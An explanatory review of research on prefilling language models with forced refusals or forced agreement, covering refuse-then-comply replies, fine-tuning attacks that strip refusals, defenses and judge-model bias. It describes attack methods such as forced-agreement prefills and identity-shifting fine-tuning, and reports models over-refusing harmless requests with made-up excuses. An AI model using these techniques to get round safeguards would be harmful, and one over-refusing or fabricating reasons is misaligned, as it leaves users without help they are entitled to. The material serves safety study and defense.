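# Do Language Models Honor or Escape a Refusal They Were Forced to Begin?

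## What does it mean to force a model to begin a refusal?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and the refusal usually starts with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Anyone who controls the model's output can type that phrase at the start of a reply and let the model write the rest. Text inserted this way is called a prefill. A prefill that begins to decline the request is a forced refusal, and one that begins to comply is forced agreement.

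Prefills have ordinary uses, such as making a model answer in a fixed format. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that safety evaluations also often rely on prefills, because they let a tester put a model into a situation and watch how it continues. Attackers force a model to begin by agreeing in order to get harmful answers. A forced refusal is a narrower test of whether a model withholds the answer when its reply already contains the words of a refusal.

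### Why the model treats the words as its own

At each step, a language model takes the whole sequence of tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. "All causal LMs, whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens," according to *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models. The library uses a chat template to turn a conversation into one long sequence, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Templates differ even between models built on the same base, and a model given the wrong control tokens performs much worse.

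For an ordinary reply, the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there until it produces an end-of-turn token. For a prefill, the software adds the chosen words after the opening marker and omits the end-of-turn token, so the turn stays open. Hugging Face has a setting for this. Its example is a request for structured data in which the user has already written the first few characters of the answer.

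The resulting sequence is identical to one in which the model chose the opening words itself. The model has learned from training on many conversations that text in this position belongs to the assistant, so it predicts how an assistant that began this way would continue.

The forced opening may still be text the model would almost never have written, and this can visibly affect how it continues. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, normally picks indie games when asked to choose between them and blockbusters. In a harmless test, Wang and colleagues started its reply with praise for blockbusters, cut off mid-sentence. The model briefly continued the praise, then wrote that its own preference leaned toward indie games. It did not mention that someone else had written the beginning.

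### What a prefill fixes and what it tests

The probability of any reply splits into two factors, one for the opening (its first few tokens) and one for the rest:

P(opening, rest | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the chance that the model starts with a particular opening, and the second is the chance that it continues in a particular way after that opening. This factorization is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any model that writes from left to right. A prefill sets the first factor to 1, however likely the model was to choose that opening itself, and the experiment then measures the second.

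An ordinary refusal test measures only the final result. If a model refuses 95 out of 100 harmful requests, those refusals may depend entirely on how its responses begin, and the score would not show this. This possibility is serious because of shallow alignment, the finding that safety training changes a model's output mainly in the first few tokens.

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, apply the same idea to harmful answers. By their formula, the chance of a harmful answer to a harmful request is the sum of two routes, one through replies that begin by refusing and one through replies that do not:

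P(harmful answer) = P(harmful answer | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harmful answer | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

The researchers estimated every term for Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 300 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge of harm. Without intervention, the model began with a refusal 90.67% of the time and gave a harmful answer 8.7% of the time. It gave harmful answers 3.67% of the time when forced to begin with a refusal, and 87% of the time when forced to begin without one. The requests were the same in both cases, so the change in opening alone made harmful answers more than twenty times as frequent.

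The formula gives 11.4% from the four figures, but the researchers measured 8.7%. With only 300 requests, chance could account for the gap. It could also arise because the model, when it chooses its own openings, probably skips the refusal mostly on milder requests, where a judge is less likely to consider an answer harmful. A forced opening is applied to every request, including those the model would always have refused. A rate measured under a forced opening may therefore differ from the rate in ordinary use.

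The gap between the two is widest for a forced refusal of a harmless request. In ordinary use the first factor is close to zero, because models rarely apologize and decline when someone asks for a recipe. The model can still compute the second factor, since it assigns probabilities to the next token after any text. But its training will have contained few examples of how such a refusal should continue, so only an experiment can show what the model will write next.

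### Four combinations of request and opening

A model honors a forced opening if it continues in the direction the opening set, and escapes if it leaves that direction, whether or not its output mentions the change. What each means in practice depends on the request.

| | Forced refusal | Forced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Honor: the model completes the refusal and withholds the answer. Escape: it declines in words and then gives the harmful answer (refuse-then-comply). | Honor: the model goes on to the harmful answer. Escape: it breaks off and refuses (recovery). |
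| **Harmless request** | Honor: the model declines something it would normally answer (over-refusal). Escape: it answers anyway. | Honor: the model gives a normal answer. Escape: it turns round and refuses a harmless request. |

Whether honoring is good or bad thus depends on whether the opening suits the request. A developer would want the model to honor a refusal of a harmful request and an agreement to a harmless one, and to escape a refusal of a harmless request and an agreement to a harmful one.

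No single combination of request and forced opening can show why a model behaves as it does. If a model completes every forced refusal of a harmful request, the request may still be influencing each later token, or the model may finish any refusal it is made to start, whatever the request. Both explanations fit the 3.67% that Kazdan and colleagues measured. A harmless request can distinguish them, because the model should escape the refusal and answer if the request still matters, but over-refuse if only the opening does. Forcing the model to begin agreeing to a harmful request gives a second comparison of the same kind. Researchers can also study whether the forced words change the model's internal state along with its text through the refusal direction, a direction in its internal activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues,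 2024) showed that removing this direction suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal.

Where the forced opening stops also matters. "I'm sorry, but I cannot" stops mid-sentence, and the easiest way to finish the sentence grammatically is to finish the refusal. If a model does this for five or six tokens, that is weak evidence that it will honor the refusal. The end of the sentence is more informative, because there the model either produces the end-of-turn token or starts on something else. Kazdan and colleagues assume that a safety-trained model normally associates a refusal with the need to stop writing, and a forced refusal tests that association.

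Calling a reply an escape also requires knowing what the model does without a prefill. It would obviously answer a request for a recipe, but its response to a borderline request is less clear, and a refusal it completes after a prefill may be the one it would have written anyway. Wang and colleagues include this comparison in their measure of resistance, the tendency of a continuation to move back toward the model's baseline behavior. They separately record whether the model, when asked, can tell that someone inserted the text. A model may resist without identifying the insertion, or identify it and still not resist.

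### How researchers score the replies

The simplest method is phrase matching, in which a program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an expression typical of refusals. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of such expressions in *WILDGUARD* from refusals they had examined by hand. The list includes "I'm sorry," "I cannot assist" and "September 2021", a date that older chatbots gave as their knowledge cutoff.

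For example, a user might ask how long to boil an egg, and the software might force the reply to begin with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". The model could then complete it as, "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that. For a firm yolk, boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." A phrase matcher would score this reply as a refusal even though it answers the question.

Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases fails systematically on forced refusals. The prefill is itself on the list, so every reply scores as a refusal, whatever the model writes next. Removing the prefill before scoring does not help much, because the rest of a genuine refusal may be only "help with that", which matches nothing on the list and so is scored as an answer.

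A judge model reads the request and the reply together. WildGuard, the moderation model that Rao and colleagues trained, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. Their guide for human annotators lists "refusal then compliance" as a separate type that does not count as a refusal, so the egg reply counts as an answer. The guide also does not count an answer with a warning attached as a refusal, but it does count a reply that answers one part of a request and declines another.

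However, WildGuard has no separate label for replies that refuse and then comply. The egg reply should get the same three labels as a plain answer with no apology. A researcher can find such cases by combining the two methods and selecting replies that contain a refusal phrase but that the judge does not label as refusals. Replies with a harmless apology would also be selected, so someone still has to read the matches.

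Rao and colleagues compared several detectors with human labels on two test sets. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that are refusals with the share of refusals that the detector flags. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | XSTest-Resp (449 replies) | WildGuardTest (1,725 request–reply pairs before filtering) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Llama-Guard2, harm label used as a stand-in for refusal | 64.1 | 53.8 |
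| WildGuard | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 | 98.1 | 92.4 |

Llama-Guard2 did poorly because it is a moderation model that detects harm, and a reply to a harmless request can be harmless whether the model answers or refuses. A question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) is one example. Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, also can't score the two cells with harmless requests. GPT-4's lead on WildGuardTest should count for slightly less, because Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to find labels that needed a second look. Human annotators also disagreed about some refusals, with an agreement score of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

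Phrase matching also makes the opposite error, missing refusals that contain no apology but give no help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of the wording of refusals in safety training, instructs its human raters to mark a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. Rao and colleagues' guide instead counts a bad attempt as compliance if it shows no sign of trying to refuse. A model that escapes a forced refusal and then offers only vague advice could therefore count as refusing under the first guide and complying under the second. Rates from studies with different judges are only roughly comparable.

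### Who can prefill a reply

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, controls the whole token sequence and can prefill it. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling takes one setting, which the simplest interface turns on automatically when the last message in a conversation is the assistant's. Some models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer. Prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block, so the model cannot reason inside it before continuing. The block stays open if the prefill is placed in the reasoning instead.

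When a model runs only on a company's servers, the company decides whether users can prefill its replies. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, and *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* described it as a way to skip preambles, enforce formats and keep a character consistent. In the worked example, the prefill denies that an AI has a favorite color, then picks green and stops at "because". This resembles a mild refusal followed by an escape, although the user typed both. By October 2025 Anthropic allowed prefills only with the extended thinking mode off.

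Anthropic withdrew support for prefilled assistant messages with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the February 5, 2026 entry in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds that the other Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later releases don't support them either, and that a request ending in a prefill returns an error. Anthropic explains that models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of prefill are unnecessary. It does not present the change as a safety measure, although the change does prevent users from forcing these models to begin by agreeing through the public interface. Some developers used prefill to steer around unnecessary refusals, and Anthropic now advises clear prompting for that purpose.

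OpenAI's interface appears never to have offered a true prefill. In *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user explains that the system always opens a new assistant message, so the model may continue the earlier text or repeat it. This is a developer's account, not official documentation. A reply in *Add_generation_prompt and continue_final_message parameters*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Groq, confirms that Groq does support prefills. Wang and colleagues also found 22 models that accept them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers.

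Outside researchers can therefore run forced-refusal experiments on open-weight models and some older closed ones, but not on Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic accepts prefills only for models released before Claude 4.6. It still lets users insert assistant messages earlier in a conversation, so a tester can give a current Claude model a finished refusal but can't make it continue an unfinished one.

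## Does a forced refusal hold when the request is harmful?

In the few unaltered models that researchers have tested, a forced refusal of a harmful request almost always holds. Kazdan and colleagues made the most direct measurement so far, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model gave harmful answers after 3.67% of forced refusals, compared with 87% of forced openings that did not refuse. The 3.67% represents 11 replies out of 300, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

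Forcing a refusal also led to fewer harmful answers than letting the model choose its own opening (11 versus about 26). Those 11 answers are cases of refuse-then-comply.

### Why forcing an opening differs from observing one

The two forced rates predict more harmful answers in ordinary use than the model gave. It began 272 of the 300 replies with a refusal and 28 without one, so the prediction is:

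0.0367 × 0.9067 + 0.87 × 0.0933 ≈ 0.033 + 0.081 ≈ 0.114

About 70% of the predicted harmful answers come from the 28 replies that do not open with a refusal. The measured rate was 8.7%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.7-point gap between the predicted and measured rates could be due to chance.

A gap could also remain even if more requests were tested, because the 28 that the model began to answer are not a random sample of the 300. They were probably milder than the rest, so the 87% measured over all 300 may be too high for them.

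The same selection affects the 3.67% rate, because the researchers also forced refusals onto the 28 requests, and a model that was about to answer is presumably more likely to escape the refusal. If most of the 11 harmful answers came from those requests, the model's own refusals fail less often than its forced ones.

The published figures are not enough to determine how large either effect is. If the model's own refusals fail as often as forced ones, its other replies would have to be harmful about 58% of the time to produce the measured total of 26 harmful answers. If its own refusals never fail, all 26 came from the other 28 replies, a rate of 93%. The forced rate of 87% lies between these two rates.

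A better comparison would sample many replies to the same request and separate them by how they happened to begin. A model's replies vary enough to make this possible. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took requests that seven models refused when the software always picked the most probable token. They then sampled ten replies to each request at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests received at least one coherent reply that did not refuse.

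### How much of the effect comes from safety training?

A model might complete a forced refusal because of its safety training, or because refusals in ordinary text tend to continue as refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared these two possibilities in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to two aligned chat models and to the base model behind each, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

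| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B, base | Llama 2 7B, aligned | Gemma 7B, base | Gemma 7B, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

The zeros for the aligned models are weak evidence that a forced refusal holds, because these models gave few or no harmful answers without a prefill. Aligned Llama 2 gave none, and aligned Gemma gave only about seven. The base models are more informative, since a five-word refusal prefill cut base Gemma's rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%, although nobody had trained it to refuse. Qi and colleagues explain that giving no help after a refusal is a natural pattern in language, which a model should already learn from ordinary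 text.

A base model, which has no safety training, can honor a forced refusal nearly as well as a safety-trained one if the opening is explicit enough. This weakens any claim that safety training alone explains the 3.67% in Llama 3. "I apologize" can lead to many things besides a refusal, and both base models gave harmful answers about 14% of the time after it. Adding "but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1% or less. The harm rate after a forced refusal therefore depends on its wording, so small differences between studies that used different openings mean little.

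Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found evidence for the opposite with a much weaker intervention, forcing only one token. They first collected refusals from each model and recorded how these began. When aligned Llama 2 refused 50 harmful requests, every refusal started with "I", and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill". Their defense draws the first token of every reply from the tokens that usually begin the model's refusals, then lets the model write the rest.

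For Llama 2, this defense makes the reply start with "I", which could just as easily lead to "I'd be happy to help". Yet Gu and colleagues report that it substantially reduced harmful output across eight kinds of attack, while the models remained useful on harmless requests. They tested Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Starting with "I" does not grammatically commit a reply to refusing, so the models must still be using the request to decide how to continue.

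Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. An explicit refusal can hold because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and in aligned models the harmful request also makes refusal more likely. Gu and colleagues chose a weaker, single-token opening for their defense because longer refusal openings constrain the reply too much and make the model less useful.

### Two defenses that control the opening

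Some companies let customers fine-tune their models by training them further on the customers' own examples. This can damage a model's refusals even when none of the examples is harmful. Kazdan and colleagues argued that many such attacks change only the first few tokens of the reply. If so, correcting those tokens should be enough to restore the refusal, and they tested two ways of doing this.

In the aligned-model defense, the original model writes the first 15 tokens of every reply and the fine-tuned model continues. In the forced-refusal defense, the software starts every reply to a harmful request with the opening words of a refusal. The table gives attack success rates in percent for two kinds of fine-tuning: identity shifting, which gives the model a new persona, and training on openly harmful examples.

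| Model and fine-tuning | No defense | Aligned-model defense | Forced-refusal defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, identity shifting | 73 | 14 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, identity shifting | 49 | 17 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B, identity shifting | 69 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful examples | 96 | 72 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmful examples | 98 | 77 | 87 |

Fine-tuning Llama 3 with identity shifting made it answer most harmful requests, but after a forced refusal it gave harmful answers only 5% of the time, compared with 3.67% for the unmodified model. The fine-tuned model therefore finished refusals as reliably as the original, within the margin of error. The training had changed how it began its replies but left its ability to complete a refusal almost intact. Fine-tuning the model to open by agreeing gave a similar result, with a forced refusal reducing its rate of harmful answers from 56% to 3%.

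The aligned-model defense left a slightly higher rate of 14% after identity shifting, which is close to the original Llama 3's 8.7%. The defense reproduces the original model's openings, including those that start to answer a harmful request, so it cannot be expected to do much better than that model.

Training on harmful examples did deeper damage, and neither defense brought the rate for Llama 3 or Gemma 2 below 70%. After a small amount of harmful training, forcing a refusal still cut Llama 3's rate from 39% to 6%, but with ten times as many examples, it cut the rate only from 92% to 65%. The damage can therefore extend more or less far into the reply, and a forced refusal can be used to measure how far.

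The forced-refusal defense is seriously limited as a practical safeguard because its results assume a perfect detector, one that flags every harmful request and no harmless ones. A real detector would miss some harmful requests, leaving the model undefended against them, and would sometimes make the model begin to refuse a harmless request. A perfect detector would also make the defense largely unnecessary, since the software could return a finished refusal instead. The aligned-model defense needs no detector, but the provider has to run a second model for the start of every reply.

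One alternative is to look for a single opening that suits every request. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this approach for models that carry out tasks such as writing code. Each candidate opening's score depends on whether the model then refuses harmful tasks and still performs benign ones. However, the scoring identifies refusals by phrases such as "I apologize", so a model that apologized and then carried out the harmful task could still count as a success.

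### Evidence that a forced refusal can fail

An earlier experiment found that forced refusals were much less effective after fine-tuning. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) altered Llama 2 7B Chat in two ways, by training on harmful examples and by identity shifting. They had the original model write five refusals of each harmful request, cut these off at different lengths, and had the altered models continue them. Each opening was therefore a fluent refusal written for that specific request, which should have made it easy to complete.

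Models still gave about half as many unsafe replies with a refusal opening as without one, even when the opening was 50 tokens long, or several lines of text. Adding an instruction that encouraged safe behavior helped a little.

The same ratio, calculated from the figures of Kazdan and colleagues, is about 7% for identity-shifted Llama 3, 25% to 29% for Mistral and Gemma 2, and 81% for Llama 3 trained on harmful examples. The two studies also differ on which training does more to stop a model from completing a refusal. Leong and colleagues found that identity shifting was generally worse, while Kazdan and colleagues found that harmful examples were clearly worse.

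The results may conflict because the studies used different generations of Llama, amounts of training, judges and refusal openings. A 50-token refusal often reaches the end of its first sentence, where the model can start a new one without breaking the grammar. This might explain why longer openings did not solve the problem. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the safest conclusion is that each fine-tuned model needs its own test.

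### What a refusal opening says about the rest of the reply

Further training can make a model begin a refusal and then comply with the harmful request. Kazdan and colleagues showed this in open-weight and commercial models, and Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) confirmed it across 16 models in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. An opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" is therefore weak evidence that a reply is safe unless one knows how the model was trained. A provider that offers fine-tuning has to check the whole reply, because a filter that checks only the apology would miss the harmful part.

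Guo and colleagues conclude that current safety training may rely heavily on memorized token sequences rather than on reasoning. That is possible, but the experiment does not establish it. Training can remove many kinds of behavior, including ones that depend on more than memory, so breaking the link is little evidence of what sustained it. They also tried to produce the effect with examples in the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged, and saw no loss of safety, so the link appears fairly stable unless someone retrains the model.

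Even without such retraining, a model may open with a refusal and then answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measures refusals with both a detector of refusal openings and judge models that read the replies. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate is 32.8% by the detector and 20.9% by the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. At least 36% of the openings that the detector flagged therefore did not lead to a refusal.

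Most of these replies were probably harmless, because more than three quarters of the 7,664 requests in the pool were benign, and answering a benign request after an unnecessary apology is a good outcome. The result still shows that a recent commercial model can open with a refusal and then answer the request. Claude Opus 5 had the opposite mismatch. Its refusal rate was 7.0% by the detector and 11.5% by the judges, because it tends to refuse conversationally, without a stock phrase.

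Howard and colleagues found a much closer match in seven open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They built a list of typical refusal openings for each model and used it to predict whether the full reply would be a refusal. Of the replies that their judges did not consider refusals, at most 1.9% matched an opening on the list. This rate was low partly because they added a new opening only if it reliably came before refusals in a separate set of replies. They also limited replies to 128 tokens, so they would have missed any answer that came after a long refusal.

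Another reason for caution is that refusal sentences may mislead the judges. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, inserted refusal sentences into harmful replies, left everything else unchanged, and checked whether nine safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, changed their verdicts. WildGuard was the most easily misled. For 37.7% of the harmful replies in one test set, at least one of three refusal sentences placed at the start changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Neutral sentences did this for only 0.7%.

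A likely explanation is WildGuard's training data. Feng and colleagues counted 10,651 refusals among its replies to harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful", so the classifier had no examples of a reply that refuses and is still harmful. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe replies were hardly affected. The researchers also reduced the problem without retraining by suppressing a small number of internal components, which lowered the average error across seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4%.

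This bias matters for every experiment in this area because a forced refusal puts the misleading sentence into every reply. If the judge's input includes that sentence, the judge may undercount harmful answers in the condition where the model appears safest. The ratio of about 50% that Leong and colleagues measured could then be too low, since their judge was Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of a classifier in which Feng and colleagues found the bias. The close match in the study by Howard and colleagues may also be partly circular, because one of their three judges was WildGuard, which often labeled harmful answers as refusals when they contained refusal sentences. Feng and colleagues did not test GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the judges that gave the lowest harm rates.

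### Few tests on newer models

No one appears to have run a direct replication on unmodified models from 2025 or 2026. This would involve forcing both a refusal and a non-refusal on the same harmful requests and comparing the results, as Kazdan and colleagues did with Llama 3, a 2024 model. Qi and colleagues tested models that are as old or older.

More recent work nearly fills this gap, but not completely. Gu and colleagues forced only one token, which is usually too little to count as a refusal, and their newest model was Qwen2.5, also from 2024. *First Token Matters* (2026) tests forced openings of one to eight tokens on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, but these openings are safety reminders, not refusals. Howard and colleagues used models from 2026, but they studied openings that the models had generated without forcing.

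The evidence for low harm rates after a forced refusal therefore comes mainly from a few small open-weight models. The rates may not be as low for newer models, whose own refusals can be worded quite differently. Claude Opus 5, for example, usually declines conversationally, so a stock apology would be an unusual opening for it. Outside researchers cannot test how it would continue from one, because Anthropic no longer accepts prefills for its current models.

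## Does a model escape a forced refusal when the request is harmless?

The models researchers have tested usually complete a forced refusal even when the request is harmless, and they often make up a reason for it. They escape more often than they do when the request is harmful, so the request has some influence, but the forced opening has much more. Most of the evidence comes from older chat models and base models.

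### A defense that relied on made-up excuses

In 2024, researchers tested a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The defense forced a model to begin refusing every request, harmful or not. They tried it on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, all open-weight chat models. The model usually went on to explain the harm in a harmful request, but when the request was harmless, it often claimed that it lacked some ability or that the user had left out necessary information.

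The defense used this difference to detect harmful requests. After the model wrote 50 tokens, a small classifier decided whether they explained a harm. The researchers had trained the classifier on Vicuna's continuations of "I'm sorry", grouped into explanations of harm and excuses for ordinary requests. The refusal stood if the classifier found an explanation of harm. If it found an excuse, the software discarded the whole reply, including the apology, and had the model answer again without a prefill. Had the model continued its first reply instead, the user would have received the excuse and possibly no answer.

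Across five kinds of attack on Vicuna, the average attack success rate fell from 94.4% to 12.8%. However, the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, so any reply that kept the forced apology counted as a refusal, whatever came after it. The remaining 12.8% are therefore almost certainly harmful requests that the classifier mistook for harmless ones, which means it missed at least that share. For an attack that hides the harmful request inside an innocent scenario, the minimum was 54%.

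GPT-4o mini also rated the harmfulness of Vicuna's replies from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.40 to 1.36, so the improvement was not just an artifact of phrase matching. On ordinary requests, Vicuna's helpfulness rating dropped slightly, from 4.36 to 4.10 out of 5.

The classifier could work only because the request still affected what the models wrote after the apology. The models tended to honor the opening in both cases but gave different kinds of reasons, which a refusal rate alone would not show.

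### How often a base model escapes an apology

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest refusal rates in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language. The model wrote eight replies to each request after each forced opening, and WildGuard labeled the replies. The table gives percentages.

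| Opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| "Okay", in a new paragraph | 81.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| "Okay", on the same line | 38.2 | 9.2 | 42.5 |
| A word of agreement | 17.7 | 3.6 | 56.5 |

Forcing the apology raised the refusal rate for safe requests from 5.5% to 89.1%. Without a forced opening, the refusal rate was 51 percentage points higher for unsafe requests than for safe ones, but after the apology the gap was only 10 points. The request still had some influence, since the model escaped about one in nine refusals of safe requests, compared with fewer than one in a hundred refusals of unsafe ones.

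The result is more striking because "I'm sorry" does not commit the model to refusing. Neither does "I apologize", which Qi and colleagues forced on two older base models. Those models still gave harmful answers about 14% of the time, while Olmo did so 0.1% of the time.

One possible reason is that newer training data contains many more refusals written by chatbots. Olmo's training data included documents with paragraphs beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", and after the forced apology the model's internal state moved closer to its state when reading those documents. The two studies also used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough.

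Escape is probably easier on everyday requests than the XSTest results suggest. XSTest's safe requests are written to sound dangerous, so a model that has just apologized can easily find something in them to object to. It would find less to object to in a request for a recipe. WildGuard also classified each reply with the forced apology included, which might have made it more likely to label the reply a refusal.

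"I'm sorry" produced similar refusal patterns in the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, so the effect is not unique to Olmo.

The best separation between unsafe and safe requests came when Olmo began a new paragraph with "Okay", which is not a refusal. It then refused 81.9% of unsafe requests and only 4.2% of safe ones. It tended to reason about the request before replying, and it described one harmful request as "a serious and illegal question". When "Okay" was on the same line instead, Olmo complied much more often. In the two Qwen models, however, "Okay" in a new paragraph reduced refusals of unsafe requests, so it is not a general safety measure.

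### How an opening gets its effect

A paragraph break does not change what "Okay" means, so meaning alone can't explain these differences. Wang, Dravid and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They experimented with mathematics, where forcing the new-paragraph "Okay" had raised Olmo's accuracy on a standard set of problems from 42% to 78%. A version of Olmo trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75% without a forced opening.

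"Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples that Olmo saw in mid-training, a late stage of its training. To test whether this caused the effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the mid-training data and retrained the model from the same earlier checkpoint, with the documents in the same order. When forced to begin with "Chicken", this model reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. On one problem, the unedited-data model continued from "Chicken" by inventing a question about chicken nuggets, while the edited-data model solved the problem. The edited-data model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food in other contexts.

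Taking "okay" out of the data did not remove its effect. In the retrained model, the word's probability after the paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers forced the word, the model still reasoned and reached 38.3% accuracy. In terms of the chain rule, the edit nearly eliminated the probability of the opening but left the probabilities of what follows it almost unchanged. The model had probably learned to associate the word with reasoning earlier, because "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training.

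A second edit did remove the effect. The researchers kept "chicken" in the reasoning examples and replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. After a forced "Okay", the retrained model wrote a new question instead of solving the problem, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

These edits changed openings that lead to reasoning, and no one appears to have made the same edits to apologies. If apologies work the same way, deleting refusals from the training data would make a model refuse less often but wouldn't help it escape a refusal that someone else began. To learn to escape, it would need examples in which an apology leads to an answer. The fine-tuning by Kazdan and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues fits this prediction, since its examples began with a refusal and then complied.

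The position of the phrase matters too. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a solution raised accuracy to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four reduced accuracy below the 38% the model reached without it. A phrase can therefore have a strong effect at the beginning of a reply and little or none later. This has not been tested for apologies either.

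### Refusal tokens

A model learns to associate apologies with refusal from whatever text its developers happened to collect. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, created such an association deliberately. They added two special tokens to Llama 3 8B's vocabulary and fine-tuned the model on examples in which every refusal began with a "refuse" token and every other reply with a "respond" token. The model learned to produce one of these tokens first and then a matching reply.

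This lets whoever runs the model adjust how often it refuses without retraining it. Before each reply, the model computes a probability for the refuse token, and the software inserts that token if the probability is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold produces more refusals, and a threshold of zero would force one on every request. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with separate tokens for five kinds of refusal, such as refusals prompted by safety concerns or by questions too vague to answer.

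One of their examples asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, a novel by H. G. Wells. With a low threshold, the model begins with the refuse token and corrects the mistake. With a high threshold, it begins with the respond token and states that Orwell wrote the book in 1952. The model generates a false claim that fits an opening committing it to answer, much as Vicuna generated made-up excuses that fit an apology.

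Jain and colleagues warn that a refusal is "not guaranteed" to follow the refuse token. On a test set of 1,379 requests, a judge model labeled 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refuse token as answers (2.8%), and 46 of the 323 that began with the respond token as refusals (14.2%). Many of the 29 were replies to questions about the model's opinions or feelings. For example, when asked for its personal opinion on climate change, the model wrote that as an AI it had none, then summarized the scientific consensus. Jain and colleagues consider this reply appropriate.

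These counts have the selection problem described earlier for ordinary refusals, because the model chose the tokens itself. A refuse token forced onto a plainly harmless request might fail to produce a refusal much more often.

Lowering the threshold comes closer to forcing a refusal. At a threshold of 0.1, the single-token model refused 22.8% of harmless requests that resemble ones it should refuse, about twice its usual rate. When the researchers applied the same threshold to only two of the five category tokens, refusals in those categories rose by 5 and 8 percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests barely changed (11.6% to 11.9%). This may be because few harmless requests suit these more specific openings.

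Jain and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention on XSTest. They turned off the refuse token, so every reply began with the respond token, whose only purpose was to introduce an answer. Refusals of safe requests fell from 16.4% to 5.6%, and refusals of unsafe requests fell from 90.5% to 63.5%. Whether the model refused still often depended on the request.

How much the request matters depends partly on the training examples. When its fine-tuning data included no harmless requests that resemble ones it should refuse, the model with the refuse token refused 32.9% of such requests in the test. Adding about 1,000 of them to roughly 10,000 refusal examples reduced this to 13.3%. The added examples presumably teach the model to choose the right token, so they may not help it escape the wrong one.

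### What newer models do

No one appears to have directly measured whether a current chat model escapes a forced refusal of a harmless request, though this would be easy to test on an open-weight model. In the test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a forced preference about games. Models may be less likely to abandon a forced apology, because apologies are common in their training data, while the forced preference was an unlikely one.

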